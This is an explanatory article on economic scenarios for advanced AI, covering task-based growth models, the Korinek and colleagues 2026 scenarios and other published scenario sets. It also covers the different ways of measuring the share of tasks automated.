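# Scenario parameters for the transition to advanced AI, including the share of tasks automated

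## Tasks, growth and scenarios: the background

An economic scenario for advanced AI combines stated assumptions about the technology, such as how much human work it can do and how quickly firms adopt it, with the path of output, wages and employment that follows from them. Economists usually produce several scenarios by running one model under assumptions that range from cautious to drastic. The central assumption is nearly always the share of human work that AI will eventually do.

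### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. The forecaster believes it or assigns it a probability, and events eventually prove it right or wrong. A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions, whether or not its author thinks they are likely. For example, an economist can work out what would follow if AI took over half of all office work by 2030 while thinking this very unlikely. Critics can still fault a scenario if its path doesn't follow from its assumptions, or if those assumptions can't all be true at once.

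Scenarios are easily mistaken for predictions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) trace three paths for the US economy to 2030, attach no probabilities to them and write that they are not predictions. Their model, called "the 2026 model" here, comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spreads through the economy in the coming year. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reported the remark with a warning that the figure, which belongs to the most extreme of the three paths, is not a prediction. The headline of an earlier news report on the same model, Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap*, states no condition. Clark's condition is looser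 than the model's, because the $44 trillion figure also requires AI to do nearly all of its work without a person and to create essentially no new knowledge work for people.

Economists turn to scenarios here because forecasting has produced so little agreement. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected published estimates of extra annual growth that range from less than 0.1 to 30 percentage points. Hardly anyone expects the average of those two. The estimates also come from different frameworks, so it is hard to see where the disagreement lies. If everyone's assumptions go through the same model, any difference in the results must come from the assumptions, which people can then debate. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek, who has worked on several of these scenario sets, says he uses the method because of "profound uncertainty" about the course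 and timing of AI.

If a set of scenarios has no probabilities, a finance ministry can't use it to tell how much to spend on preparing for each case. Economists also disagree about which cases belong in the set. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive companion to the 2026 model, some economists who read a draft considered the extreme case a thought experiment rather than a scenario, while others thought the mildest case understated what the data already show.

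### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most of these scenarios treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A task is a type of work, such as drawing blood, and an instance is a single performance of that task, such as drawing a particular patient's blood on a Tuesday morning.

Anthropic uses the example of a nurse to show how AI could change the tasks in a job, taking her tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. AI cannot bathe a patient, so that task is unchanged. It can help the nurse draft discharge instructions or plan the care schedule for a shift. Economists call this augmentation, because the nurse still does the task, only faster or better. Automation is when software does the whole task, as it may when charting a patient's vital signs or ordering the ward's supplies. Some tasks are new, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients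 by urgency.

For each task, employers choose between labour and capital, which includes software and the computers that run it as well as ordinary machines. A hospital will hand charting to software if the software costs less than a nurse's time. The task then moves from labour to capital, along with the income attached to it.

Counting automated tasks is different from counting lost jobs. The nurse keeps her job because it includes plenty of other work. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, point out that a taxi driver also makes arrangements with passengers and collects fares, but the driver might well lose the job to a self-driving car.

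### Where the task view comes from

Nakamura and Zeira trace the first model of this kind to a 1961 paper by Champernowne, but later work mostly builds on Joseph Zeira's 1998 paper, *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. Zeira studied inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them, because where wages are low a worker costs less than the machine. Productive countries therefore automate first, which widens their lead.

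Aghion, Jones and Jones reduce Zeira's model to its simplest form. Output is the product of many tasks, each raised to a power that gives its weight. One unit of labour does one unit of any task that firms have not yet automated, and one unit of capital does one unit of any task that they have. If firms assign workers and machines as well as they can, the whole list of tasks collapses into a short formula:

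Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. In competitive markets, α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If automated tasks make up 40 percent of the total weight, the owners of capital receive 40 percent of income. Automating tasks that make up another 10 percent of the total weight raises their share to 50 percent.

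Taken at face value, the formula implies that automation reduces labour's share of income, since automation only ever raises α. Nakamura and Zeira consider this a shortcoming of the 1998 model, because it means labour's share falls to zero in the long run, and the historical record shows no such decline.

Zeira's model also does not specify which tasks machines take. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) answered that question for the computers of their day. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with record-keeping or repetitive assembly, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. They matched descriptions of job requirements to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, people did less routine work and more nonroutine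 cognitive work, especially in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimate that these shifts explain about 60 percent of the rise in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

The line that Autor and his co-authors drew between the two kinds of task no longer holds. They listed legal writing and medical diagnosis among the tasks that computers would help with rather than take over, and they gave driving through city traffic as an example of something nobody could reduce to rules. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and Korinek and colleagues use contract review as a standard example of work that AI does. Autor and his co-authors had attributed the limit to computers' need for explicit instructions, but present AI systems learn from examples. Sorting work into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do is still a useful method.

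Autor and colleagues also warned that a machine can take over work without reproducing everything a person did, and that warning still applies. They note that cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers do without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The remaining puzzle was why labour's share of income had not dwindled away. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed in 2018 that the economy keeps creating new tasks, which people do first. Railways put stagecoach drivers out of work but created jobs for engineers, conductors and repairmen. In their model, as Korinek and colleagues describe it, new labour-intensive tasks enter at one end of a fixed range while old tasks, already automated, drop out at the other. How workers fare depends on whether automation or the creation of new tasks is faster.

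Nakamura and Zeira extend this idea and conclude that unemployment due to automation should fall towards zero over time. Their conclusion rests partly on the assumption that labour's share of income never falls to zero. This fits the past quite well, but they acknowledge that it is an assumption about the future. Scenario builders disagree about whether new tasks for humans will keep appearing at anything like the past rate as AI advances.

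### Ordinary growth and how to measure a departure from it

The usual benchmark for the United States is growth of about 2 percent a year in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Korinek and colleagues note that incomes per person have doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and that growth reached 4.7 percent in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom.

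**The no-AI path** extends that benchmark forward, following the economy as it would develop without AI. Economists measure scenario results against this path rather than against today's economy. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 model, US GDP on this path rises from about $30.98 trillion in January 2026 to $33.56 trillion in January 2030. In the mildest scenario, it reaches $34.10 trillion. GDP in that scenario grows by about 10 percent in four years, but AI accounts for only $0.54 trillion of the total, which appears in the results as 1.6 percent.

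Nobody can observe the no-AI path, and the longer people use AI, the more any estimate of it depends on assumptions. The path differs from business as usual, a scenario in which AI exists and continues to automate work at the pace of past decades.

**Total factor productivity (TFP)** growth is the GDP growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional labour and capital. In the no-AI path of the 2026 model, for example, the labour force grows by 0.33 percent a year and labour receives 60 percent of income, so extra workers contribute 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.2 percentage points of growth. Capital grows by 2 percent and receives the other 40 percent of income, so it contributes 0.8 points. GDP grows by 2 percent, and the remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Economists interpret it as the effect of better technology and better ways of working, but it also includes anything else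 that the labour and capital terms miss.

**The labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers. Nakamura and Zeira put its long-run average at about two thirds, with a decline in recent decades, and the 2026 model starts from 60 percent. At that share, workers in a $30 trillion economy receive $18 trillion. If output grows by 10 percent to $33 trillion while the labour share falls to about 54.5 percent, workers as a group still receive about $18 trillion, and the owners of capital receive the entire $3 trillion gain.

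**The elasticity of substitution** measures how easily the economy replaces one task's output with another's. At a value of 0.5, if contract reviews become 10 percent cheaper relative to other tasks, firms buy only about 5 percent more of them relative to the rest, so total spending on reviews falls. When the elasticity is below 1, tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit total output.

If an economy has two equally important tasks, and machines raise the output of one tenfold while the output of the other stays the same, the effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output rises to about 1.8 times its original level, and it can never more than double, however productive the machines become. With an elasticity of 2, it rises to more than four times its original level and can keep growing without limit as the machines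 improve.

This number has large consequences, but the evidence for it is thin. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate across just three broad groups of occupations, and they report that other estimates range from below 1 to above it. Nakamura and Zeira need a value above 1 because firms in their model would otherwise not adopt every new task.

### The two poles

Scenario sets range from continued ordinary growth to the rapid automation of most work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes his work with Donghyun Suh, which compares business as usual with two scenarios in which transformative AI arrives in 5 or 20 years. Transformative AI here means AI that remakes the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution.

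Climate economists have adopted the same pair of scenarios. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) has one case in which AI affects long-run growth about as modestly as earlier information technology did, and another in which it sets off a new industrial revolution. To represent past industrial revolutions, the paper multiplies growth by about 2.1 to 2.5, which would raise annual growth per person from 1.8 percent to between 3.7 and 4.5 percent. The fastest AI scenarios go far beyond that range, so they have no historical precedent.

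The slow and fast scenarios differ in whether human work remains essential. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the slow case as "AI as a tool". Output rises, but the scarcity of human thinking limits how far. As AI becomes abundant, a growing share of capital goes into supporting the tasks that still need people. In the fast case, production does not require human thinking, and growth probably accelerates until physical capital, such as factories and equipment, becomes scarce.

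Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines without workers. The labour share of income would fall sharply, but total income would be much larger, so wages could rise or fall.

In the imaginary economy with two tasks, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and people still do the second task at a fixed output, no change to the first task can more than double total output. This limit disappears once machines do both tasks. A scenario's place between the poles therefore depends heavily on what share of tasks AI performs and whether that share can ever reach 100%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the saving on each task and the elasticity of substitution. Two economists who agree on everything AI will be able to do in 2030 can still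 predict very different economies if one uses an elasticity of 0.5 and the other uses 2.

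## How scenario sets are structured

Anyone who builds a set of scenarios has to decide which assumptions vary between cases and which stay fixed. They also choose a starting point, an end date, a path to compare the results with, how far apart to put the cases, and whether to say how likely each one is. Published sets differ on all of these choices.

### Start, finish and spacing

The cases in a simple set differ in little except a date. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, describes three cases. In business as usual, AI raises productivity and automates some cognitive work, and the people it displaces move into jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones. In the other two cases, AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as the ability to perform every task humans can perform. This takes 20 years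 in one case and 5 in the other.

The 20-year and 5-year AGI cases reach the same end point, so they differ only in how long people have to adjust. Business as usual instead assumes that people will always find harder tasks to move on to. Korinek ran all three cases through the same model, which he built with Donghyun Suh. Output grows at its past rate in business as usual and much faster in the two AGI cases. Wages rise at first in every case, then collapse in the AGI cases as machines come close to doing every task.

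The timelines in this set start in December 2023, so the 5-year case runs to the end of 2028. Korinek's JVI slides from October 2024, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, have the same three cases, but AGI now arrives "within 3-5 years" in the fast one. That moves its arrival to between late 2027 and late 2029. To check such a scenario against events, a reader needs its start date.

Korinek and colleagues instead fix the date and vary how far AI has advanced by then. Their three cases, modest, substantial and extreme, all end at the start of 2030. They stop there largely because they leave out rapid advances in robotics, an omission that matters more with each extra year. All three start from the same two mid-2026 measurements of how much work AI touches and how widely people use it. The paths are almost identical up to that point and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so current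 data can't show which path the economy is on. Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three can be ruled out.

### What varies and what stays fixed

Korinek and colleagues vary two groups of assumptions. The first covers the pace of AI, meaning how much human work it can affect, how widely people use it and how much it saves on each task. The second covers disruption, such as how often AI replaces a worker outright, how many new tasks appear for people and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. Almost all of these assumptions are more disruptive in the extreme case than in the modest one.

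This makes the contrast between the cases clear, but it leaves out combinations in which the assumptions don't move together. In one, which Korinek and colleagues mention only in a footnote, AI improves and spreads as in the substantial case but displaces workers as in the extreme one, and investors supply little extra capital. GDP ends up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, yet workers' total income falls short of that path by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. In all three main cases, workers' total income ends up slightly above the no-AI path, so a reader who looked only at those would conclude that AI never makes workers as a group poorer.

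An assumption that stays fixed across scenarios can matter just as much. Korinek and colleagues use the same figure in all three cases for how readily investors supply more capital when its return rises. With that figure, GDP in the extreme case ends 32 percent above the no-AI path. The gain drops to 21 percent if capital is harder to get, and rises to 43 percent if investors will supply any amount at an unchanged return. That 22-point spread is more than three times the gap between the modest and substantial cases.

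The IMF took the opposite approach at a workshop in December 2025, where about 50 economists and AI experts discussed two futures over a five-year horizon. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, report that both futures had the same technology, able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, and differed only in the speed of adoption. In one future, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow AI adoption, and in the other AI spreads with little friction. Any difference in jobs or tax revenue between the two must therefore come from adoption. However, the set has no case in which the technology itself stalls.

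*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, compares two scenarios that differ in one major assumption and sets many smaller ones at random. In Tool World, AI only assists people, mainly by making human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI systems also do jobs and research on their own, and firms can add more of them by buying computing hardware. Both scenarios start from the same 2025 economy and run to 2045. Instead of using a share of tasks automated, Sytsma assumes that AI can replace workers completely in Agent World and not at all in Tool World.

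Nobody knows how productive such AI workers would be or how much hardware each would need. Sytsma therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from chosen ranges and comparing the two worlds in each run. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent with no AI. By 2045 the Agent World economy was, on average, about 3.6 times the size of the Tool World economy.

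That average is a poor guide to a typical run, because a few runs with explosive growth pull it up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 percent. Over 20 years, growth of 4.6 percent instead of 2.0 percent makes an economy about 1.65 times as large, which is less than half the headline figure. In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead, because the AI workers were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

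The percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that Agent World has a 98 percent chance of growing faster. He acknowledges that some of those ranges have little support. The best predictor of the gap between the worlds is the number of AI workers that a unit of computing hardware can run. His range for it spans a factor of 1,000, and he labels it "highly speculative". He also assumes that each AI worker is worth at least one average human worker, though he says existing systems may fall short of that. Agent World has no AI accidents and no costly transition, so he presents its results as an upper bound.

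The end date also affects how different the scenarios look. In most of Sytsma's runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to diverge from his other world. If he had stopped in 2030, as Korinek and colleagues do, the two would have looked much alike.

### Numbers and narratives

The sets by Korinek, by Korinek and colleagues and by Sytsma all put numbers through equations. Other sets consist of written accounts of a future year. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which civil servants use to test policies. It starts from three paths for AI's abilities up to 2030, on which progress slows, continues or takes off. Each scenario then gets a score from 1 to 5 on six axes:

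| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, and a high score for security means that AI mostly does what people intend. Both ends of the scale are plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI well ahead of what existed when the office published the set in June 2026.

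The method dates from 2023, when the office worked with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent and implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the narratives and, after criticism from reviewers, made job losses a separate factor from adoption, so a scenario could include heavy use of AI without heavy job losses.

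The experts' votes for diversity don't show which scenarios they expect, and the office treats likelihoods as out of scope. The office also assumes that the UK government does nothing in response to AI, so that departments can add their own policies and test them. The Department of Health and Social Care dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows and tested its plans against the other three. It reasoned that the health service needs to know how it will use advanced AI, and can take for granted that such AI will exist.

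The two kinds of set have opposite strengths. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. The written accounts explain the difference with factors that growth models rarely include, such as laws that keep people involved in decisions, or two US companies that dominate the market and take the profits overseas. The accounts can't show how much each factor matters.

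Consumer spending is an important factor that the narrative includes and the model leaves out. In Transformation Economy, people who lose their jobs buy less, which wipes out almost all of the growth that AI would have brought. Korinek and colleagues' model can't produce this result because, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out, it calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it.

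In Take-Off, however, AI displaces even more workers, but the economy booms because the wealthy spend more on luxuries and firms invest heavily. Either story could be true, but neither is backed by equations, so a reader can't check why lost wages cancel growth in one scenario and not in the other. A model would have to specify how much the rich spend and how much firms invest, and use the same rule in both scenarios.

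Narrative sets, like the 2026 model, bundle assumptions. Take-Off is the only scenario with a 5 for capability, and it has a 1 for both security and cooperation, so nobody can tell from this set how much of its danger comes from very capable AI and how much from the arms race around it.

The four main sets compare as follows:

| | Korinek | Korinek and colleagues | Sytsma | Government Office for Science |
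|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 | 3 | 2, with 1,000 runs | 5 |
| Compared with | Business as usual | No-AI path, 2% growth | No-AI path, 1.8% growth | Each other |
| Starting point | Late 2023 | Measurements from mid-2026 | The 2025 economy | AI as of 2026 |
| End | AGI after 5 or 20 years | Start of 2030 | 2045 | 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 |
| What varies | Whether and when AGI arrives | Pace of AI and disruption to workers | Whether AI can work on its own, plus random draws | Six scored factors |
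| What stays fixed | The economic model | Ease of substitution, supply of capital, speed of wage changes | Starting economy, population growth | No UK policy response |
| Spacing | By date | Across the range of published estimates | Two opposite extremes | For variety, by expert vote |
| Probabilities | Above 10% for each case | None | None | Out of scope |

### Where to put the extremes

Korinek and colleagues chose their range to match what others had published. The modest case is slightly above an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, and the extreme case is similar to those in research on AGI and in stories such as *AI 2027*. Some of the economists who read a draft thought the extreme case was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already fell short of the data. Both criticisms could be right, since they concern opposite ends of the range.

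By Korinek and colleagues' starting measurements, people and firms in mid-2026 used AI for about 1.4 percent of all the work that humans did before AI. In the extreme case, that share reaches 30 percent by the start of 2030, a twentyfold rise in three and a half years. Anthropic says this would probably require self-improving AI and quick adoption. Korinek and colleagues leave out important parts of the feedback between AI research and automation. They assume the result of self-improvement and work out what would follow, so their model can't show whether the economy could reach the extreme case. The critics are right about that, but it may not matter to a government that wants to test its unemployment insurance against a severe shock.

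The complaint about the modest case also has some merit. The case assumes that the saving on each task doesn't improve between 2026 and 2030, although AI use almost triples, to 4 percent of work. Korinek and colleagues call their starting measurement conservative. It gives only half weight to uses in which AI assists a person, counts tasks with little AI use as zero and relies on data from late 2025. The model also leaves out the boost to demand from building data centres, which is already part of measured GDP.

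US labour market data don't yet show which scenario the economy is following. AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, even though its use has grown quickly. Korinek and colleagues say this could mean either that the economy is on the modest path and the effects will stay small, or that it is at the very start of a more extreme path.

Outcomes could fall outside the scenarios at either end. The lowest setting in Anthropic's interactive version is no AI adoption, which gives ordinary growth. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* points out that the scenarios leave out a burst AI bubble, which could leave the economy worse off than that. Human extinction is also missing, although Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of it at more than 10 percent over the next decade. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI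 might reshape the economy* adds that the scenarios omit political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI development. The extreme case combines very high economic growth with very large numbers of people having to change jobs, and assumes that nothing else goes badly wrong.

### Why the middle case looks likelier than it is

Readers can easily mistake the middle of three scenarios for the estimate and the outer two for its margin of error, and labels can encourage this. Korinek called AGI in 20 years his "baseline", but said only that its probability, like that of the other two cases, was above 10 percent. That is enough to justify his advice to prepare for all three, much as an investor spreads money across several assets, but it doesn't rank them. Someone could agree with him while giving business as usual a 75 percent chance or a 15 percent chance.

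The IMF workshop also produced confusing terminology. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that policymakers can't assume any single baseline for the future of AI, but then call the slower of their two futures "baseline diffusion". Sytsma uses "baseline" to mean an economy without AI. A reader of these reports could easily take all three uses to mean "what we expect".

How central the middle scenario is depends on the measure. In the 2026 model, GDP ends 1.6 percent above the no-AI path in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent above it in the substantial one, and 32.4 percent above it in the extreme one. The substantial figure is about half the 17 percent midpoint between the other two. It is nearer the middle in ratios, at about five times the modest figure and a quarter of the extreme one. The gaps widen because each successive scenario raises the number of tasks AI can do, the share of those tasks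 people use it for, and the amount it saves each time, and these effects multiply.

Suppose an economist gives the modest case a 60 percent chance and the other two 20 percent each. Her average expected gain in GDP is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 8.3 + 0.2 × 32.4, or about 9.1 percent. That is slightly more than the gain in the substantial case, even though she thinks the modest case is three times as likely, because the 20 percent chance of a 32.4 percent gain pulls up the average. A forecast close to the middle case therefore doesn't mean the forecaster expects the middle case to happen.

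The survey that accompanies the 2026 model offers only partly independent support for the substantial case. Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expect from AI and put each person's answers through the model. The median gain in GDP was 8.6 percent, very close to the substantial case. But the survey covered only five of the model's assumptions. For the others, including how many new tasks AI creates for people, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial case's values, which produced some of the agreement. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half of respondents implying gains from 3 to 19 percent.

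A set with only two scenarios has no middle case for readers to misread, but they may assume the outcome will fall halfway between the two. Sytsma expects growth to land somewhere between his two worlds, without saying where. The UK set has two scenarios in which AI progress continues on its current trend, and many readers will treat those as the most likely. But even if the trend continues, the set gives no single answer on employment, because one of these scenarios has steady employment and the other has mass layoffs.

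## What "share of tasks automated" means

"Share of tasks automated" can mean the share of work that AI is able to do, the share that people actually use AI for, the share that AI does alone, or the share that people have lost after new tasks make up for some of the loss. In the substantial case of the 2026 model, these shares are 30, 12, 9 and 6.75 percent, respectively, at the start of 2030.

### The five numbers behind each scenario

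Korinek and colleagues describe what AI does in production with five numbers.

**The affected share (m)** is the fraction of human work tasks that AI can affect. Each task counts in proportion to what employers paid for it in 2024, before AI use had spread. If contract review accounted for 1 percent of all pay that year and AI can help with it, it adds 1 percentage point to m, even if no law firm has bought the software yet.

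**The diffusion share (d)** is the fraction of instances of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI. If they use AI for 40 of every 100 contract reviews, d for contract review is 40 percent. Multiplying m by d gives the AI-performed share, which covers every instance that AI does alone or with a worker.

**The gain per task (a)** is how much the cost of one instance of a task falls when someone uses AI for it. Korinek and colleagues measure it in log points, a unit based on natural logarithms. A gain of 0.45 multiplies the cost by e^−0.45, or about 0.64, so a $100 contract review would cost about $64. The same money would buy about 57 percent more reviews.

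**The automation share of AI use (ψ)** is the fraction of AI-performed instances that AI does outright, without a worker. The rest is augmentation.

**The reinstatement ratio (ρ)** is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated. At 0.25, people gain one new task for every four they lose.

| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share (m) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
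| Diffusion share (d) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (a) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share of AI use (ψ) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reinstatement ratio (ρ) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

These values are all assumptions, though some in the modest scenario are close to present-day measurements. Korinek and colleagues let m and d rise from 14 and 10 percent in mid-2026 but hold ψ and ρ constant within each scenario, so the scenarios differ slightly from the start. At that point, AI takes part in 1.4 percent of work in all three, but it does 0.7 percent outright in the modest scenario and nearly 1.3 percent in the extreme one.

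The results depend on m and d only through their product. If AI can affect 20 percent of work and firms use it for 60 percent of that, AI performs 12 percent of all work. The share is the same in an economy where the figures are 30 and 40 percent, and the model gives both economies the same output and wages. The two would still need different policies, because the technology is the main limit in the first, while many firms in the second haven't adopted what already works.

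The line between automation and assistance is blurry. If software drafts a tax return and an accountant checks it, either label could apply. In the survey that accompanies the 2026 model, Korinek and colleagues counted an answer describing this kind of arrangement as half automated. A respondent who gave that answer for every task would get a ψ of 0.5, even though a human checks everything AI does in that scenario.

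It is also hard to say when AI "can" affect a task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate nearly 19,000 tasks by whether AI could at least halve the time needed to do them at the same quality. Some tasks were rated as meeting this threshold only with extra software or access to a company's internal data. The best-known earlier index, from 2023, gives such tasks half weight.

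Suppose AI alone could speed up 20 percent of an occupation's work, and AI with the extra software could speed up another 40 percent. The occupation's exposure is then 20, 40 or 60 percent, depending on whether the work that needs the extra software gets no credit, half credit or full credit. Mouchel and colleagues found that this choice determines whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index, and that no data can show which choice is right. They also warn that their index doesn't measure the share of an occupation that AI will automate.

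Other sources count tasks differently. In its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use its AI model Claude, Anthropic estimates the share of an occupation that Claude can perform, giving less weight to tasks at which Claude often fails. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed if any available technology could take over a meaningful part of it at an acceptable cost, and records separately whether AI is central to that technology. Its exposed share therefore includes warehouse tasks that ordinary robots could do even if AI never improves again, as well as tasks in which people keep the central role.

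### How one scenario produces many headlines

In the substantial case, AI can affect 30 percent of human work, and people use it for 40 percent of the instances of that work, so the AI-performed share is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent. AI does three quarters of that (9 percent) outright, and workers do the other 3 percent with AI's help. New tasks for people then offset a quarter of the 9 percent, or 2.25 percentage points, leaving a net loss of 6.75 percent of human work.

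Those percentages all refer to the work that people did before AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62.4 percent of that work. The same 12 percent of human work is therefore about 19 percent of cognitive work. It is a smaller share of all tasks in the economy, because machines and software were already doing some of them. Human work accounted for 60 percent of all spending on tasks in 2024, so AI takes part in 7.2 percent of all tasks, measured by spending (0.6 × 12).

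| Share in 2030, percent | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Human work done with AI | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Human work that AI does outright | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Net loss of human work after new tasks | 1 | 6.75 | 27 |
| Cognitive work that AI can affect | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Cognitive work done with AI | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| All spending on tasks, done with AI | 2.4 | 7.2 | 18 |

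The size of the gap between the scenarios also depends on the measure. The extreme case's affected share is 2.5 times the modest case's, its AI-performed share is 7.5 times as large, and its net loss of human work is 27 times as large.

The figure 48 percent of cognitive work appears twice in the table, with different meanings. In the substantial case, it is the share that AI can affect. Anthropic describes this as AI being capable of half of all knowledge work, but notes that people still do most of these tasks without it. In the extreme case, it is the share that people actually do with AI or hand over to it. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* described the substantial case as AI "performing" half of all knowledge work, which is true only of the extreme case. Its readers would associate that much AI work with a GDP gain of 8.3 percent,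 but in the model it goes with a gain of 32.4 percent.

A vague denominator also causes confusion. Axios describes the extreme case as AI performing nearly a third of the economy's work. That is correct as a share of the work people did before AI, but the figure is 18 percent if the economy's work also includes what machines and software were already doing.

### Counting tasks, hours or pay

The simplest way to calculate the share is to count every task equally. A massage therapist's record-keeping then counts as much as giving massages. Many studies partly correct for this by giving tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice the weight of those it labels "supplemental", but a task's importance is a poor guide to how much time it takes. Barbers, for example, rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they presumably spend far more time cutting hair.

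*Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tried to weight tasks by hours instead. O*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks and pick the longer one in each. They then calculated durations that fit these comparisons and add up to a seven-hour working day.

With the usual core and supplemental weights, 44 percent of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed to AI, but those tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, take up only 16 percent of the working day. For actuaries, exposure rises from 37 percent of tasks to 89 percent of working time, because they spend most of the day on analysis and calculation. Measuring exposure by hours instead of task counts removes 11 occupations from the list of the 25 most exposed. Nine of those 11 are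 clerical or customer service jobs, and the occupations added include statisticians and economists.

The direction of these corrections is more reliable than the exact percentages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the rankings with 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, and the rankings agreed with the workers' consensus about as well as a typical worker did. But for 64 percent of occupations, no set of durations fitted all the rankings, so they had to drop some.

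Weights don't always matter this much. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) scores the duties listed in Civil Service job adverts, which tend to put the most important first. One vacancy scores 43.3 percent when every duty counts equally and 49.3 percent when each duty counts half as much as the one before. The gap is small because the duties have fairly similar scores. The paper then multiplies a vacancy's score by its pay bill to get what it calls the "AI opportunity", which is the pay for work that AI might affect. This would equal the employer's saving only if AI did all of that work for free.

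Weighting by pay, as Korinek and colleagues do, changes the share automated again. For example, two people might work the same hours, one for $60 an hour and the other for $20. If AI takes over half of the better-paid person's work and none of the other's, it has automated 25 percent of their combined hours but 37.5 percent of their combined pay. Weighting by pay is better for estimating how much income is at stake, but less useful for estimating how many people are affected, because a low-paid occupation can employ millions and still add little to total pay.

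The 62.4 percent for cognitive work doesn't quite fit the 2026 model's own definition, because it is a share of employees, not of pay. The two shares are equal in the model only because all workers start with the same wage. Managers and professionals actually earn more than most manual workers, so the true pay share is probably higher. If it were 70 percent, the substantial case's 12 percent would be 17 percent of cognitive work instead of 19.

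### Whose list of tasks, and from when

Machines now do most of the work that people did two centuries ago, so the starting value of an automated share depends on how far back the list of tasks goes. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a fixed list of everything humans can do and starts with 60.8 percent of it already automated. The 2026 model starts near 1 percent because its list contains only the tasks that people still did in 2024.

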